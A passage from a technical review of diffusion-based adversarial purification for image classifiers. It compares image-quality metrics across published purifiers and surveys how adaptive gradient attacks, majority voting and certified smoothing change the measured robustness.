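To convert an ℓ2 distance d to PSNR, square it and divide by the number of pixel values, which gives the mean squared error. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and on a scale from 0 to 1 the largest possible value is 1, so

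$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{3072}{d^2}$$

As d increases from 1.077 to 3.641, the mean squared error rises from 0.00038 to 0.0043 and the PSNR falls from 34.2 dB to 23.6 dB. On the 0-to-255 scale, the typical error per value rises from about 5 steps to about 17, and the largest error in an image rises from 8 steps to about 80.

The average distance also rose on ImageNet, from 3.5 to 17.7, in a test on 200 images with a budget of 4/255 and t* = 0.15. This is a loss of about 14 dB, regardless of the number of pixels.

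Denoising brings the picture closer to the original than the very noisy picture from the first stage, but not closer than the adversarial picture was before purification. On CIFAR-10, the distance to the original rose from 1.1 to 9.0 when the purifier added noise, then fell to 3.6 after denoising.

Liu and Wei then replaced the attack with random noise of the same maximum size. Purification raised the distance from 1.004 to 3.598, almost exactly as it had with the attack, so nearly all of the final distance comes from the purifier. With much stronger noise, purification did bring pictures closer to the originals, reducing a distance of 4.0 to 3.8 and one of 8.0 to 5.3. By this measure, the purifier helps only when the picture starts further from the original than the purifier's own error would put it. An attack at 8/255 cannot move a CIFAR-10 picture that far, because its ℓ2 size is at most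 8/255 × √3072, or 1.74.

### Why the labels recover anyway

The error in a purified image has two parts:

$$f(x+\delta) - x = \big[f(x) - x\big] + \big[f(x+\delta) - f(x)\big]$$

The first bracket is the change the purifier would make to the clean picture, and the second is the remaining effect of the attack. Liu and Wei call f(x) the anchor point because purified versions of slightly different inputs gather around it instead of x.

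To measure the second part alone, they fixed the purifier's random numbers, so that the same input always gave the same output. They then purified many slightly perturbed copies of each image. The copies started at an average distance of 1.004 from their centre and ended at 0.241. When the random numbers varied instead, purified copies of a single clean image lay 3.282 from their centre. Liu and Wei describe the shrinking with a compression rate:

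$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\lVert f(x+\eta) - f(x)\rVert}{\lVert \eta \rVert}$$

η is a small random perturbation. The average rate for the standard version was 0.231, which would reduce a change of 8 steps to the equivalent of about 2. Many images that an attack could push across a classifier's boundary with a change of 8 steps would not cross it with a change of 2.

Liu and Wei tested this explanation by measuring how large a perturbation had to be to fool the classifier on each image, then combining those sizes with the compression rates to predict robust accuracy. They predicted 26.0% for the standard version and measured 23.7%. For DDIM they predicted 10.6% and measured 10.9%, and for the reverse-only version they predicted 40.9% and measured 34.9%. The reverse-only prediction was too high, possibly because the purifier compresses some perturbations less than others.

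The compression comes mostly from the denoising stage. A diffusion model pulls a picture towards more probable pictures. The pull is strongest in directions where natural images hardly vary, such as pixel-level speckle, and weak in directions where they do vary, such as the shape of an object. A small perturbation shrinks because it lies mostly in the directions where the pull is strong. The noise-adding stage also fades the picture, but this reduces a perturbation by only about 10%.

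The purifier changes the picture much more than the attack does, but it harms classification far less. On clean images, the standard purifier lowered accuracy from 94.8% to about 86%. Its changes aren't aimed at the classifier's weaknesses, so most of them barely affect the label. They still matter to a person who wants the original picture back.

The robust accuracies above assume an attacker who knows the purifier's random numbers. When the purifier drew new numbers after the attack, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.9% instead of 23.7%. Each draw alters the picture differently, and a perturbation computed for one draw works poorly on another. About two-thirds of the 71.9% came from the same random variation that makes the picture differ from its original. Removing the variation would make the output more predictable but also remove much of this protection.

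### Why FID improved but did not track robustness

Purification lowered the FID between the attacked and the clean images, even though it moved each image further from its own original. Both can happen because FID compares the statistics of sets of images. Purification gave the images the statistics of ordinary photographs again without restoring the individual originals.

Nie and colleagues' theory suggests a link between this kind of similarity and robustness, because it shows that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as t* grows. But Liu and Wei found no consistent relation between the two. The table gives the FID between purified and clean images, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the random numbers fixed.

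| Version | FID, t* = 0.02 | Robust accuracy, t* = 0.02 | FID, t* = 0.15 | Robust accuracy, t* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.198 | 1.0% | 0.139 | 35.3% |
| Reverse-only | 0.150 | 3.5% | 0.201 | 43.0% |
| DDIM | 0.225 | 0.4% | 0.148 | 15.6% |

For the reverse-only version, FID got worse while robust accuracy rose from 3.5% to 43.0%. At t* = 0.15, the standard and DDIM versions had nearly the same FID, but one was more than twice as robust as the other. A set of images can look natural overall whether or not the purifier has shrunk the perturbation in each one. These FIDs are much smaller than usual because Liu and Wei used a smaller set of features to suit their 1,000 images, so the scores can be compared only with each other.

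Comparing the images' meaning using CLIP features did no better. CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with captions, and it gives similar features to pictures of similar things. At t* = 0.01, standard purification brought attacked images slightly closer to their originals in these features, yet almost none withstood the attack. At t* = 0.15, purification moved the images further from their originals, yet 35% of them withstood the attack.

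### Quality tables that disagree

Work on faster purifiers gives quality scores for ImageNet. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (Lei, Yam and colleagues, 2024) presents OSCP, which purifies an image in one denoising step. OSCP compresses the image into a smaller code, adds noise to the code, and uses a network trained to go directly from a noisy code to a clean one. A standard edge detector draws an outline of the attacked image, which guides the network to keep the shapes in place. OSCP takes about 0.1 seconds per image, compared with about 11 seconds for DiffPure on the same hardware.

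They compared both methods with the clean originals of 1,000 ImageNet images, attacked at 8/255.

| Image compared with the clean original | LPIPS | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked, not purified | 0.1547 | 34.21 dB | 0.8906 |
| Purified with OSCP | 0.2370 | 24.13 dB | 0.7343 |
| Purified with DiffPure | 0.2616 | 24.11 dB | 0.7155 |

Lei and colleagues conclude that OSCP preserves the picture better than DiffPure, but its advantage is small on LPIPS and SSIM and negligible on PSNR. The attacked image scores better on all three measures before purification than after either method, and both methods lower PSNR by about 10 dB. This agrees well with Liu and Wei's result, which they obtained on larger pictures with a different kind of purifier.

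The comparison also puts DiffPure at a disadvantage. Both methods ran at t* = 0.25, but DiffPure usually uses 0.15 on ImageNet. Its noise at 0.25 is nearly twice as strong relative to the picture. OSCP's best-known result, a robust accuracy of 74.19%, comes from t* = 0.2 and a weaker attack, so its accuracy and quality scores were measured on different images.

A high success rate in the face-recognition test doesn't show that corrected faces look like the originals. The attack made a recognition system mistake each face for a chosen target person, and a correction counted as successful if the system no longer matched the face to the target. OSCP succeeded on 97.8% of faces with the FaceNet system, and heavy Gaussian blur succeeded on 51.4%. The test doesn't check whether the system recognises the original person again, so a corrected face that resembled nobody would also pass.

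#### What the DBLP table compares

*DBLP* (Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah, 2025) reports a much larger gain over DiffPure. The method resembles OSCP, but it trains the network on a different mixture of random noise and attack and combines outlines drawn at several levels of blur.

| Row | LPIPS | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial image | 0.0975 | 26.17 dB | 0.7764 |
| DiffPure | 0.2616 | 24.11 dB | 0.7155 |
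| OSCP | 0.2370 | 24.13 dB | 0.7343 |
| DBLP | 0.1012 | 26.03 dB | 0.7655 |

According to the caption, the row for the adversarial image compares the purified image with the attacked one. The other rows compare purified images with clean ones, so the table has no baseline score for the unpurified attacked image against the clean image. But even with an attack budget of 8/255, that score would be at least 30.1 dB, which is 4 dB more than DBLP's output.

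The mislabelled-looking row does contain useful information, because DBLP's output is slightly closer to the attacked image than to the clean one on all three scores. If x is the clean image, x + δ the attacked one and x̂ the output, then

$$\lVert \hat{x} - (x+\delta)\rVert^2 = \lVert \hat{x} - x\rVert^2 - 2\langle \hat{x} - x,\ \delta\rangle + \lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

The left side can be smaller than the first term on the right only if ⟨x̂ − x, δ⟩ is more than half of ‖δ‖², which means that more than half of the perturbation, measured along its own direction, is still in the output. The gap between the two averages is only 0.14 dB, so this is weak evidence that DBLP may recover labels without removing most of the perturbation.

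The comparison with the other purifiers is doubtful too. The scores for DiffPure and OSCP are identical to those Lei and colleagues reported, using an attack budget of 8/255 and t* = 0.25. The DBLP scores appear again in a test of the method's parts, next to a robust accuracy of 75.6%, which is reported elsewhere for an attack at 4/255. DBLP was therefore probably tested with half the attack budget used for the other two.

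That test of DBLP's components supports this suspicion. Without outlines, DBLP had an LPIPS of 0.1386, far better than OSCP's 0.2370 with outlines, yet their SSIM scores were almost the same (0.7409 and 0.7343). LPIPS values also depend on the network used to compute them, and neither paper names the one it used. The comparison within DBLP is more trustworthy because only the outlines changed. Adding them lowered LPIPS from 0.1386 to 0.1012 and raised robust accuracy from 74.2% to 75.6%, so outlines seem to help with both.

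#### Two scores for the same kind of attack

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *MANI-Pure* that purification brings CIFAR-10 images closer to the originals. Their method measures the strength of each frequency band in the attacked image and uses the result to set how much noise to add at each pixel. It gives more weight to the weak bands, where they find that attacks do the most damage. During denoising, it uses the frequency method of Pei and colleagues, which copies the broad shapes from the input.

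| Image compared with the clean original | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked, not purified | 0.820 | 0.440 |
| DiffPure | 0.834 | 0.211 |
| Frequency method | 0.917 | 0.121 |
| MANI-Pure | 0.927 | 0.113 |

The frequency method accounts for 0.083 of the 0.093 gain in SSIM over DiffPure, and the adaptive noise accounts for the other 0.010.

These results seem to contradict Liu and Wei because the two studies report different SSIMs for the attacked images, 0.820 in one and 0.965 in the other. They roughly agree on the purified images, for which DiffPure's SSIM is 0.834 in one and 0.796 in the other. With a baseline of 0.965, even MANI-Pure's 0.927 would mean that purification made the images less similar to the originals.

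The strength of the attack explains some of the difference between the two studies. Liu and Wei's PGD took many small steps and typically changed a pixel value by about 5, where the limit was 8. The PGD settings in *MANI-Pure* use fewer, larger steps, which would probably bring more values to the limit. The choice of reference image doesn't explain the difference, since both studies compare with the clean originals.

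By the SSIM formula, if the perturbation is unrelated to the picture, multiplying its squared size by some factor multiplies SSIM's shortfall from 1 by at most that factor. A perturbation that used the whole budget would have 2.6 times the squared size of Liu and Wei's, so the shortfall would grow from 0.035 to at most 0.091. SSIM would then be at least about 0.91, still well above 0.82.

The rest of the gap may come from how the two teams computed SSIM, which depends on the window, whether the picture is converted to grey, and the assumed range of pixel values. Resolution also affects SSIM. The attacked images of Lei and colleagues and of Liu and Wei both have a PSNR of 34.2 dB, but their SSIM is 0.891 on ImageNet and 0.965 on CIFAR-10. In a picture 32 pixels wide, an 11-pixel window covers a third of the width and usually contains strong contrast, which masks noise. Many windows in a large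 photograph contain only sky or wall, which have little contrast to mask it.

MANI-Pure's classifier is CLIP, which normally takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. If the team computed SSIM after enlarging the images, each window would have covered a much smaller and smoother part of the scene, and the noise would have lowered the score more. The paper doesn't give the SSIM settings or the attack behind these scores, so this is a guess.

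The LPIPS results also conflict. DiffPure halves the distance in the MANI-Pure test on CIFAR-10 but raises it by about two-thirds in the test by Lei and colleagues. An attack can also disturb the features LPIPS uses to compare images, so part of the improvement on CIFAR-10 may come from repairing those features rather than from making the picture look better.

### Distance in a network's features

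Pei and colleagues argue in *Divide and Conquer* that pixel distance is the wrong measure, because an attacked image is very close to the original in its pixels but gets the wrong label. They instead compare purified and original images by the classifier's internal features, and report that their region-by-region method gives the smallest distance for both clean and attacked inputs.

Comparing images by their distance in a classifier's features is a reasonable way to study why the classifier succeeds or fails, but it is weak evidence of image quality. The label depends on those features, so a small distance shows little more than that the original label was restored. If the classifier ignores the exact pattern of a dog's coat, the distance can be small even when the correction has changed that pattern.

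Park and colleagues, who developed PuriFlow, used a more independent measure. They attacked ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 8/255 and measured the damage in a different network, VGG-19. Their content distance is the squared difference between the features of two images at one layer l, averaged over positions in the picture:

$$D_l(x,\hat{x}) = \frac{1}{W_l H_l}\sum_{u,v}\big[\Phi_l(x)_{u,v} - \Phi_l(\hat{x})_{u,v}\big]^2$$

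Φ_l gives the features, and W_l and H_l are the width and height of the layer. Super-resolution followed by shrinking reduced this distance at every layer they measured, from the second block of the network to the fifth. Using this measure, they found that super-resolution restores the early layers better than diffusion does, even when t* rises from 0.01 to 0.09. Combining the two methods reduced the distance throughout.

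Early-layer distances are a closer test of visible detail than the classifier's final features, and they agree with the pixel results. Diffusion restores an image's content better than its fine detail. Park and colleagues themselves note that diffusion output is often further from the original than the attacked image was.

Their test of repeated super-resolution also shows that a picture can move towards the right label while moving away from the original. They compare this with methods that generate a picture by lowering a classifier's loss, where the result can be far from any real photograph.

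### What theory allows

Two theorems describe how far closeness, natural appearance and correct labels can conflict. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2018) consider a random clean image X, a damaged version Y, and a restored image X̂ made from Y alone. Distortion is the average difference between X and X̂, such as the squared error. Perceptual quality is measured by a distance d between the distributions of restored and natural images, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. FID is a rough estimate of such a distance.

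They define a curve that gives the best perceptual quality available at each level of distortion D:

$$P(D) = \min_{p(\hat{x}\mid y)} d(p_X, p_{\hat{X}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat{X})] \le D$$

Δ measures the difference between two images, and the minimum is over all possible restorers. By the theorem, if d is convex in its second argument, as many common distances are, then P(D) never rises as D grows and the curve is convex.

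Allowing more distortion never rules out a restorer, so the best available quality can't get worse. The curve is convex because any two restorers on it can be mixed, with a weighted coin toss deciding which one handles each image. The mixture's distortion is the weighted average of theirs. Because d is convex, the mixture's perceptual distance is at most the weighted average of theirs. The curve can't lie above the mixture, so between the two points it lies on or below the straight line joining them.

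The conflict arises because many different originals could have produced the same noisy picture. If a dog's fur could have had many patterns, the guess with the lowest squared error is their average, a smooth blur unlike real fur. A restorer that picks one plausible pattern produces a natural picture, but the fur usually doesn't match the original.

Blau and Michaeli show that a restorer can achieve perfect perceptual quality with at most twice the lowest possible squared error, which lowers PSNR by at most 3 dB. A restorer that draws a random image from those consistent with Y, each with its correct probability, has perfect perceptual quality and exactly twice the lowest error. Given Y, the true image and the drawn one are independent draws from the same distribution, so their squared difference is on average twice the variance, and the variance is the lowest possible squared error.

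Given this limit, the trade-off can't account for DiffPure's loss. Leaving the attacked CIFAR-10 images alone gives 34.2 dB, so the best possible restorer does at least as well. Perfectly natural pictures are therefore possible, in principle, at about 31.2 dB or better, but DiffPure's output reaches only 23.6 dB. Most of the difference must come from the method, which covers the input with noise and then has the denoiser estimate what was there. The frequency method uses the attacked input again at every step, and in the MANI-Pure test its images were much closer to the originals than DiffPure's. However, the 31.2 dB figure assumes a restorer built with knowledge of how the attack changes images, which a defender often doesn't have.

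Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019) add classification in *On the Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*. For a fixed classifier, they ask for the lowest error rate ε that a restorer can achieve within limits on both distortion and perceptual distance:

$$C(D,P) = \min_{p(\hat{x}\mid y)} \varepsilon(\hat{X}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat{X})] \le D,\ \ d(p_X,p_{\hat{X}}) \le P$$

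This function also never rises as either limit loosens, and it is convex. The same coin-toss argument proves convexity, because the error rate of a mixture of two restorers is the weighted average of their error rates. Reaching the lowest possible classification error may therefore require a less faithful or less natural picture. The repeated super-resolution and the denoiser of Liao and colleagues, which added a pattern that favoured the right answer, both moved towards lower classification error and a less faithful or less natural picture.

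The theorem limits the best possible restorer but doesn't predict how much a real one loses. Against weak attacks, Morimoto and colleagues' second attack restored most labels with a change far smaller than the original perturbation. Restoring labels therefore doesn't require a loss of 10 dB against every attack, although an attacker who adapts to the corrector may make the necessary loss larger.

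### What a fair quality table needs

The first row of a quality table should compare the attacked image, before purification, with the clean original, using the same images and software as the other rows. Without that row, a reader can see which purifier does the least damage but not whether any of them brings the image closer to the original. Three more comparisons separate the causes of the remaining error. The example values are Liu and Wei's distances on CIFAR-10, converted to PSNR.

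| Comparison | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked image with the clean original | Damage from the attack | 34.2 dB |
| Purified clean image with the clean original | Damage from the purifier | About 23.8 dB |
| Purified attacked image with the clean original | Both together | 23.6 dB |
| Purified attacked image with the purified clean image, using the same random numbers | What remains of the attack | About 47 dB |

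The second and fourth examples are approximations from tests with random noise, and an attack built against the purifier could leave more of its perturbation behind. Even so, they show why one average is not enough. A tester who saw only the 23.6 dB figure might blame leftover perturbation and add more noise, which would make the picture worse.

Testers should run the same attack at the same budget against every purifier in the table, and measure robust accuracy and image quality on the same images with the same t*. Because changing t* trades accuracy against quality, a fair comparison would vary it and plot the two against each other for each method. The gap between 0.820 and 0.965 for attacked CIFAR-10 images shows why testers should also state the resolution, the SSIM settings and the network used for LPIPS.

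Evaluations of purifiers that use randomness should run each image through the purifier several times and report the worst results as well as the average. An archive that corrects a photograph keeps only one output, which may have lost a detail such as a soap bubble even if the average result is good.

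## Correction against an attacker who knows the method

A corrector can undo nearly every ready-made attack and still fail when the attacker takes the corrector into account. In *FlowPure*, Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) trained a network to turn attacked CIFAR-10 images back into clean ones. PGD attacks computed on the classifier alone cut the classifier's accuracy to 0.04%, and correction raised it to 92.23%, with no loss on clean images. When the attacker computed the perturbation through the corrector as well, accuracy fell to 1.17%.

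The first test overstates the corrector because the attacker solved a different problem. A ready-made attack raises the loss of g(x), but the protected system computes g(f(x)), where f is the corrector. The test shows only that f disturbs perturbations built for g, and other perturbations within the same budget may pass through f intact. To find them, an attacker needs the gradient of the whole system, which the chain rule splits into two parts:

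$$\nabla_x L(g(f(x)),y) = J_f(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\hat{x}} L(g(\hat{x}),y), \qquad \hat{x}=f(x)$$

The matrix J_f lists how much each output value of the corrector changes with each input value. Many correctors have seemed robust mainly because J_f was hard to calculate.

### Getting a gradient through the corrector

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2018) proposed transforming images before classification, for example by JPEG compression. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed that such defences worked mostly by hiding the gradient, and that attackers could work around this.

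The first is BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which is for correctors with no usable gradient. Zhang and colleagues used it against the RAW pipeline. It replaces J_f with the matrix of a smooth stand-in for the corrector. The simplest stand-in returns its input unchanged, which is reasonable if the corrected picture resembles the original. With this stand-in, the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the corrected picture and applies it directly to the input.

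The second, for correctors that act randomly, is EOT (expectation over transformation), which averages the gradients from N runs with different random numbers ξ:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x L\big(g(f_{\xi_i}(x)),y\big)$$

Räber and colleagues' tests of image compression show why one attack is not enough to judge a corrector. They compared JPEG with Hyperprior, a neural-network compressor, by compressing ImageNet images before a ResNet-50 classified them. The table gives accuracy under PGD attacks at 4/255. For JPEG, "own gradients" means the gradients of a version with smoothed rounding.

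| Attack | JPEG | Hyperprior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.30% | 78.73% |
| On the classifier alone | 65.68% | 48.76% |
| Using the compressor's own gradients | 8.72% | 78.84% |
| BPDA, input returned unchanged | 18.70% | 10.94% |
| BPDA, network trained to imitate the compressor | 5.19% | 0.98% |

An attack on the Hyperprior compressor succeeded on nearly every image when it used gradients from an imitation of the compressor. It almost always failed when it used the compressor's own gradients, even though full access to a system's gradients normally gives the strongest attack. When Räber and colleagues replaced those gradients with random noise, accuracy stayed the same, so the gradients had contained no useful information.

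### DiffPure under successive tests

DiffPure is difficult to attack because it draws fresh noise at every step, and because computing an exact gradient normally requires storing the intermediate results of about 100 denoising steps, which takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation to recover the gradient. They measured a robust accuracy of 70.64% with AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

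Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, argued that the adjoint method depends too much on the accuracy of the equation solver. They instead computed gradients through a surrogate, a version of the purifier with far fewer and larger steps, and tested the attacked images on the full purifier. Under PGD with EOT, accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients. BPDA, which many earlier papers had treated as the strongest available attack, left accuracy at 81.45%. The standard AutoAttack was also weaker than PGD with EOT, leaving accuracy at 63.60% even with surrogate gradients. A separate attack in *ADBM* (2024) gave a similar result, reducing a reported accuracy of 71.29% to 45.83%.

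*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the attacker the exact random numbers that the purifier will draw in the final test. Liu and Wei report the resulting accuracy as 16.8%.

| Evaluation | Attack | Random numbers in the final test | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | New | 70.64% |
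| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT, surrogate gradients | New | 46.84% |
| Liu and colleagues | Gradient attack with known random numbers | Same as in the attack | 16.8% |

The fall from 70.64% to 46.84% corrects an overestimate caused by an earlier attack that was weaker than it needed to be. The 16.8% figure applies only if the attacker knows the purifier's random numbers, which would require learning the seed or state of the generator. It shows how well the purifier removes the attack when chance plays no part, but doesn't predict what an ordinary attacker would achieve. Liu and colleagues also used a smaller diffusion network in DiffPure, so the last two rows aren't strictly comparable.

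Any randomness the attacker doesn't know gives some protection. One version of DiffPure adds random noise both at the start and during denoising. When the attacker knew only the starting noise, this version kept a significant part of its robustness because the later noise was still unknown. A version that adds noise only at the start lost nearly all its robustness when the attacker knew that noise.

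EOT doesn't remove this protection because it attacks the purifier's average behaviour, while the final test uses a single draw. Liu and Wei found a correlation of only 0.17 between perturbations made with EOT and the best perturbation for one particular draw, and of 0.08 between perturbations made for two different draws. They therefore describe EOT as a transfer attack, which is made against one system and tried on another.

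The measured accuracy also depends on the number of attack steps and the number of draws per step. For the original DiffPure, Liu and colleagues measured 69.04% with 20 steps and one draw per step, 55.96% with ten draws, and 48.93% with 200 steps and 20 draws. On ImageNet, the strongest of these settings took about seven days on eight graphics cards for 1,024 images. Few research groups can repeat such a test for every new purifier, and a test with fewer steps or draws may overstate how well the purifier works.

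### The diffusion model as the target

In diffusion purification, a neural network computes the direction of each denoising step, and the attacker controls what goes into that network. For this reason, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, dispute the usual explanation of why purification should work, which is that the model always produces a natural picture close to its input and the attacker can only hope that some of the perturbation survives.

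Their argument can be written in terms of the finished pictures alone. Let p(x̂ | x) be the probability that the purifier turns the input x into the picture x̂, and let q(x̂) be the probability that the classifier assigns to wrong labels for x̂. The attacker wants to increase

$$Q(x) = \int q(\hat{x})\,p(\hat{x}\mid x)\,d\hat{x}$$

The classifier sees only the finished picture, so q(x̂) doesn't depend on x once x̂ is given. The gradient is therefore

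$$\nabla_x Q(x) = \int q(\hat{x})\,\nabla_x p(\hat{x}\mid x)\,d\hat{x}$$

The attacker can succeed only by changing which pictures the purifier tends to produce, making those that the classifier gets wrong more likely. Nobody can calculate p directly. But each finished picture is a fixed function of the input and the random numbers, so the same gradient can be written as an average over those numbers:

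$$\nabla_x Q(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\nabla_x\, q(f_\xi(x))\big]$$

EOT estimates this average. Given exact gradients and enough draws, an ordinary attack not designed for diffusion models steers the diffusion model towards harmful pictures.

The attack changes only the network's inputs and leaves the diffusion model's weights fixed, although Kassis and colleagues describe it as modifying the weights. The derivation applies to any smooth random corrector and doesn't show how far a perturbation of 8/255 can steer one. The case that diffusion purification fails in practice therefore depends on their experiments.

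### Faults in the gradient code

Several groups had tried to obtain exact gradients by checkpointing. The program stores only the picture after each denoising step and recalculates everything else when it needs the gradient. This is exact only if the second calculation repeats the first, and Kassis and colleagues found several ways in which existing code could go wrong:

- A common software library converts the time t into a different numerical format. If the checkpointing code doesn't do the same, rounding errors build up and the diffusion model receives slightly different times in the two calculations.
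- Some purifiers use random numbers to guide the denoising, and the code has to reuse the same numbers when it recalculates a step.
- Guided purifiers compare the picture with the original input at each step. The input therefore affects the output by a second route, which earlier code left out of the gradient.
- Most tests averaged too few random draws, which made the gradients noisy.

Kassis and colleagues wrote DiffGrad, a replacement that fixes these faults and can process up to 128 draws at once. The missing guidance gradients mattered most for MimicDiffusion, a purifier that generates an image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67%. When the attack used the full gradient, the classifier labelled most of the 128 purified copies correctly for only 25.78% of images.

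The improvement is harder to establish for DiffPure. Kassis and colleagues measured 48.05% when they purified each finished attack image once, and compared this with 62.11% from Liu and colleagues. However, the main table of Liu and colleagues lists 62.11% for a version of DiffPure with extra training and 55.96% for the original, so the gain may be about 8 points instead of 14. Lee and Kim had already reached 46.84% with approximate gradients, so exact gradients added little to the best earlier attack in this kind of test.

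### Why one purification is not enough

A random purifier may give the right label on one run and the wrong one on the next. Wang, Fu and colleagues, in *DiffHammer*, describe the resulting danger as resubmission risk. If each purification of an attacked image leads to a wrong label with probability p, the image withstands M independent attempts with probability

$$(1-p)^M$$

A test that purifies each image once can't show how many images will withstand repeated attempts. Suppose such a test finds a robust accuracy of 80%. If each attempt has a 20% chance of succeeding on every image, only about 11% of the images will withstand ten attempts. If every attempt succeeds on a fifth of the images and none succeeds on the rest, 80% will withstand any number of attempts.

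Averaged over many images, that test gives a fair estimate of how often a single attempt by the attacker would fail, so Kassis and colleagues go somewhat too far in calling it statistically invalid. But it is a mistake to treat the estimate as the share of images that are safe.

Wang and colleagues instead count an image as correct only if all of several purifications, typically ten, lead to the right label. Kassis and colleagues also propose changing the defence. The system purifies the image K times and returns the most common label:

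$$c = \mathrm{mode}\big\{g(f_{\xi_1}(x)),\ldots,g(f_{\xi_K}(x))\big\}$$

With p = 0.2 and K = 10, the probability of six or more wrong labels is about 0.6%. An attacker must therefore find a perturbation that works on most runs of the purifier. Like the vote over JPEG copies, this method returns a label but doesn't choose a picture. An operator could keep one of the copies that received the winning label, but Kassis and colleagues didn't test the quality of those copies.

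The table gives their results for AutoAttack with DiffGrad, with ten purifications at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and eight at 4/255 on ImageNet. GDMP is a guided purifier that keeps its output close to the input. WideResNet and DeiT-S are classifiers.

| Images and classifier | Purifier | All purifications right | Majority vote right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | DiffPure | 17.19% | 39.45% |
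| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | GDMP | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | DiffPure | 12.11% | 29.69% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | DiffPure | 21.09% | 32.81% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | GDMP | 20.70% | 32.83% |

The vote roughly doubled accuracy in most rows, but the attacks still usually succeeded. Using 128 copies instead of ten raised the vote's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 39.45% to 47.72% for DiffPure and from 16.80% to 32.81% for GDMP, but increased the purification time from 6.5 to 26.5 seconds. Each figure comes from only 256 images, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

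The low figures in the "all purifications right" column are partly due to the purifier itself. Collaert and colleagues ran DiffPure ten times on unattacked CIFAR-10 images. On average, 89.99% of the labels were correct, but only 73.69% of the images were labelled correctly all ten times. Kassis and colleagues compare the strict robust accuracy with a clean accuracy from a single purification, which makes the attack look more damaging than it was. Their test also checked ten purifications at every attack step and stopped at the first error, so the attacker could get far more than ten chances.

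Kassis and colleagues then dropped the limit on how much each pixel could change and allowed smooth, coordinated changes that kept the LPIPS distance below 0.05. Against DiffPure with the majority vote, this attack reduced accuracy to 0% on ImageNet and to about 3% on CIFAR-10. These figures can't be compared directly with the others because the attacker worked under a different limit. Still, a corrector that keeps some robustness at 8/255 may have almost none against other kinds of change.

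### Defences that hold up better

Collaert and colleagues also built a random version of FlowPure. Both versions use flow matching, which trains a network to move images in a straight line from a starting point x₀ to a clean image x₁. The network is given a point on the line, x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁, and learns to predict the direction x₁ − x₀. In the first version, x₀ is an attacked image and purification uses no randomness. In the random version, x₀ is pure noise. The purifier mixes the input with some noise, then moves it back towards a clean image in steps, adding a little fresh noise at each step.

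They tested it with the DiffHammer attack, which searches for a group of purification runs that one perturbation can defeat and concentrates on those. The table gives robust accuracy over ten purifications.

| Purifier | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, all ten right | CIFAR-100, average | CIFAR-100, all ten right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 40.64% | 17.70% | 15.87% | 5.20% |
| FlowPure, random version | 43.12% | 21.87% | 16.06% | 5.33% |

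The gain is small on CIFAR-10 and practically zero on CIFAR-100. Collaert and colleagues conclude that none of the purifiers they tested is good enough against an attacker with full access. The figures may also be too high. Kassis and colleagues found that the original DiffHammer code handled the surrogate method incorrectly. When they ran the same attack on DiffPure with their own gradients, the share of images with all ten labels correct fell from 22.66% to 10.16%. FlowPure has not been tested with these gradients.

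Certified methods avoid the contest with ever stronger attacks by proving a limit. In denoised smoothing, the system adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, denoises and classifies each one, and returns the most common label. If that label has a share of at least p_A, no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can change it. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, R is about 0.58, while an attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can reach an ℓ2 size of 1.74. The method needs thousands of copies per image to establish p_A with confidence. It guarantees the label of the vote and says nothing about whether any of the denoised pictures matches the original.

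Räber and colleagues found that compressors that produce realistic pictures are harder to attack than those that produce blurred or artificial-looking ones. They used CRDR, a compressor with adjustable realism. At high realism, it replaces detail lost in compression, such as leaf texture, with plausible detail. The table gives accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet images under attacks of size 4/255 that use the compressor's own gradients.

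| CRDR setting | No attack | 10 attack steps | 100 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low realism | 46.14% | 16.24% | 8.24% | 7.68% |
| High realism | 62.02% | 36.10% | 20.84% | 19.22% |

Part of the advantage of high realism is that the pictures are easier to recognise even without an attack. They also resist the attack better. After 400 steps, robust accuracy was 31% of standard accuracy at high realism, compared with 17% at low realism. CRDR draws no random numbers, so this advantage can't come from random variation between runs.

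Räber and colleagues argue that hidden gradients don't explain it either. They measured how irregularly the loss varies around an attacked image and found it similar at low and high realism. But in both settings the loss was about six times as irregular as for the classifier alone, so some gradient hiding probably affects both. The ten-step attack, which they used for most of their comparisons, clearly overstated the robustness of both. Adding CRDR to 11 classifiers that were already among the most robust on a public benchmark made all of them less accurate.

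For image correction, this kind of robustness has the same cost as diffusion purification, because the invented detail need not match the original.

### Which uses face an adaptive attacker

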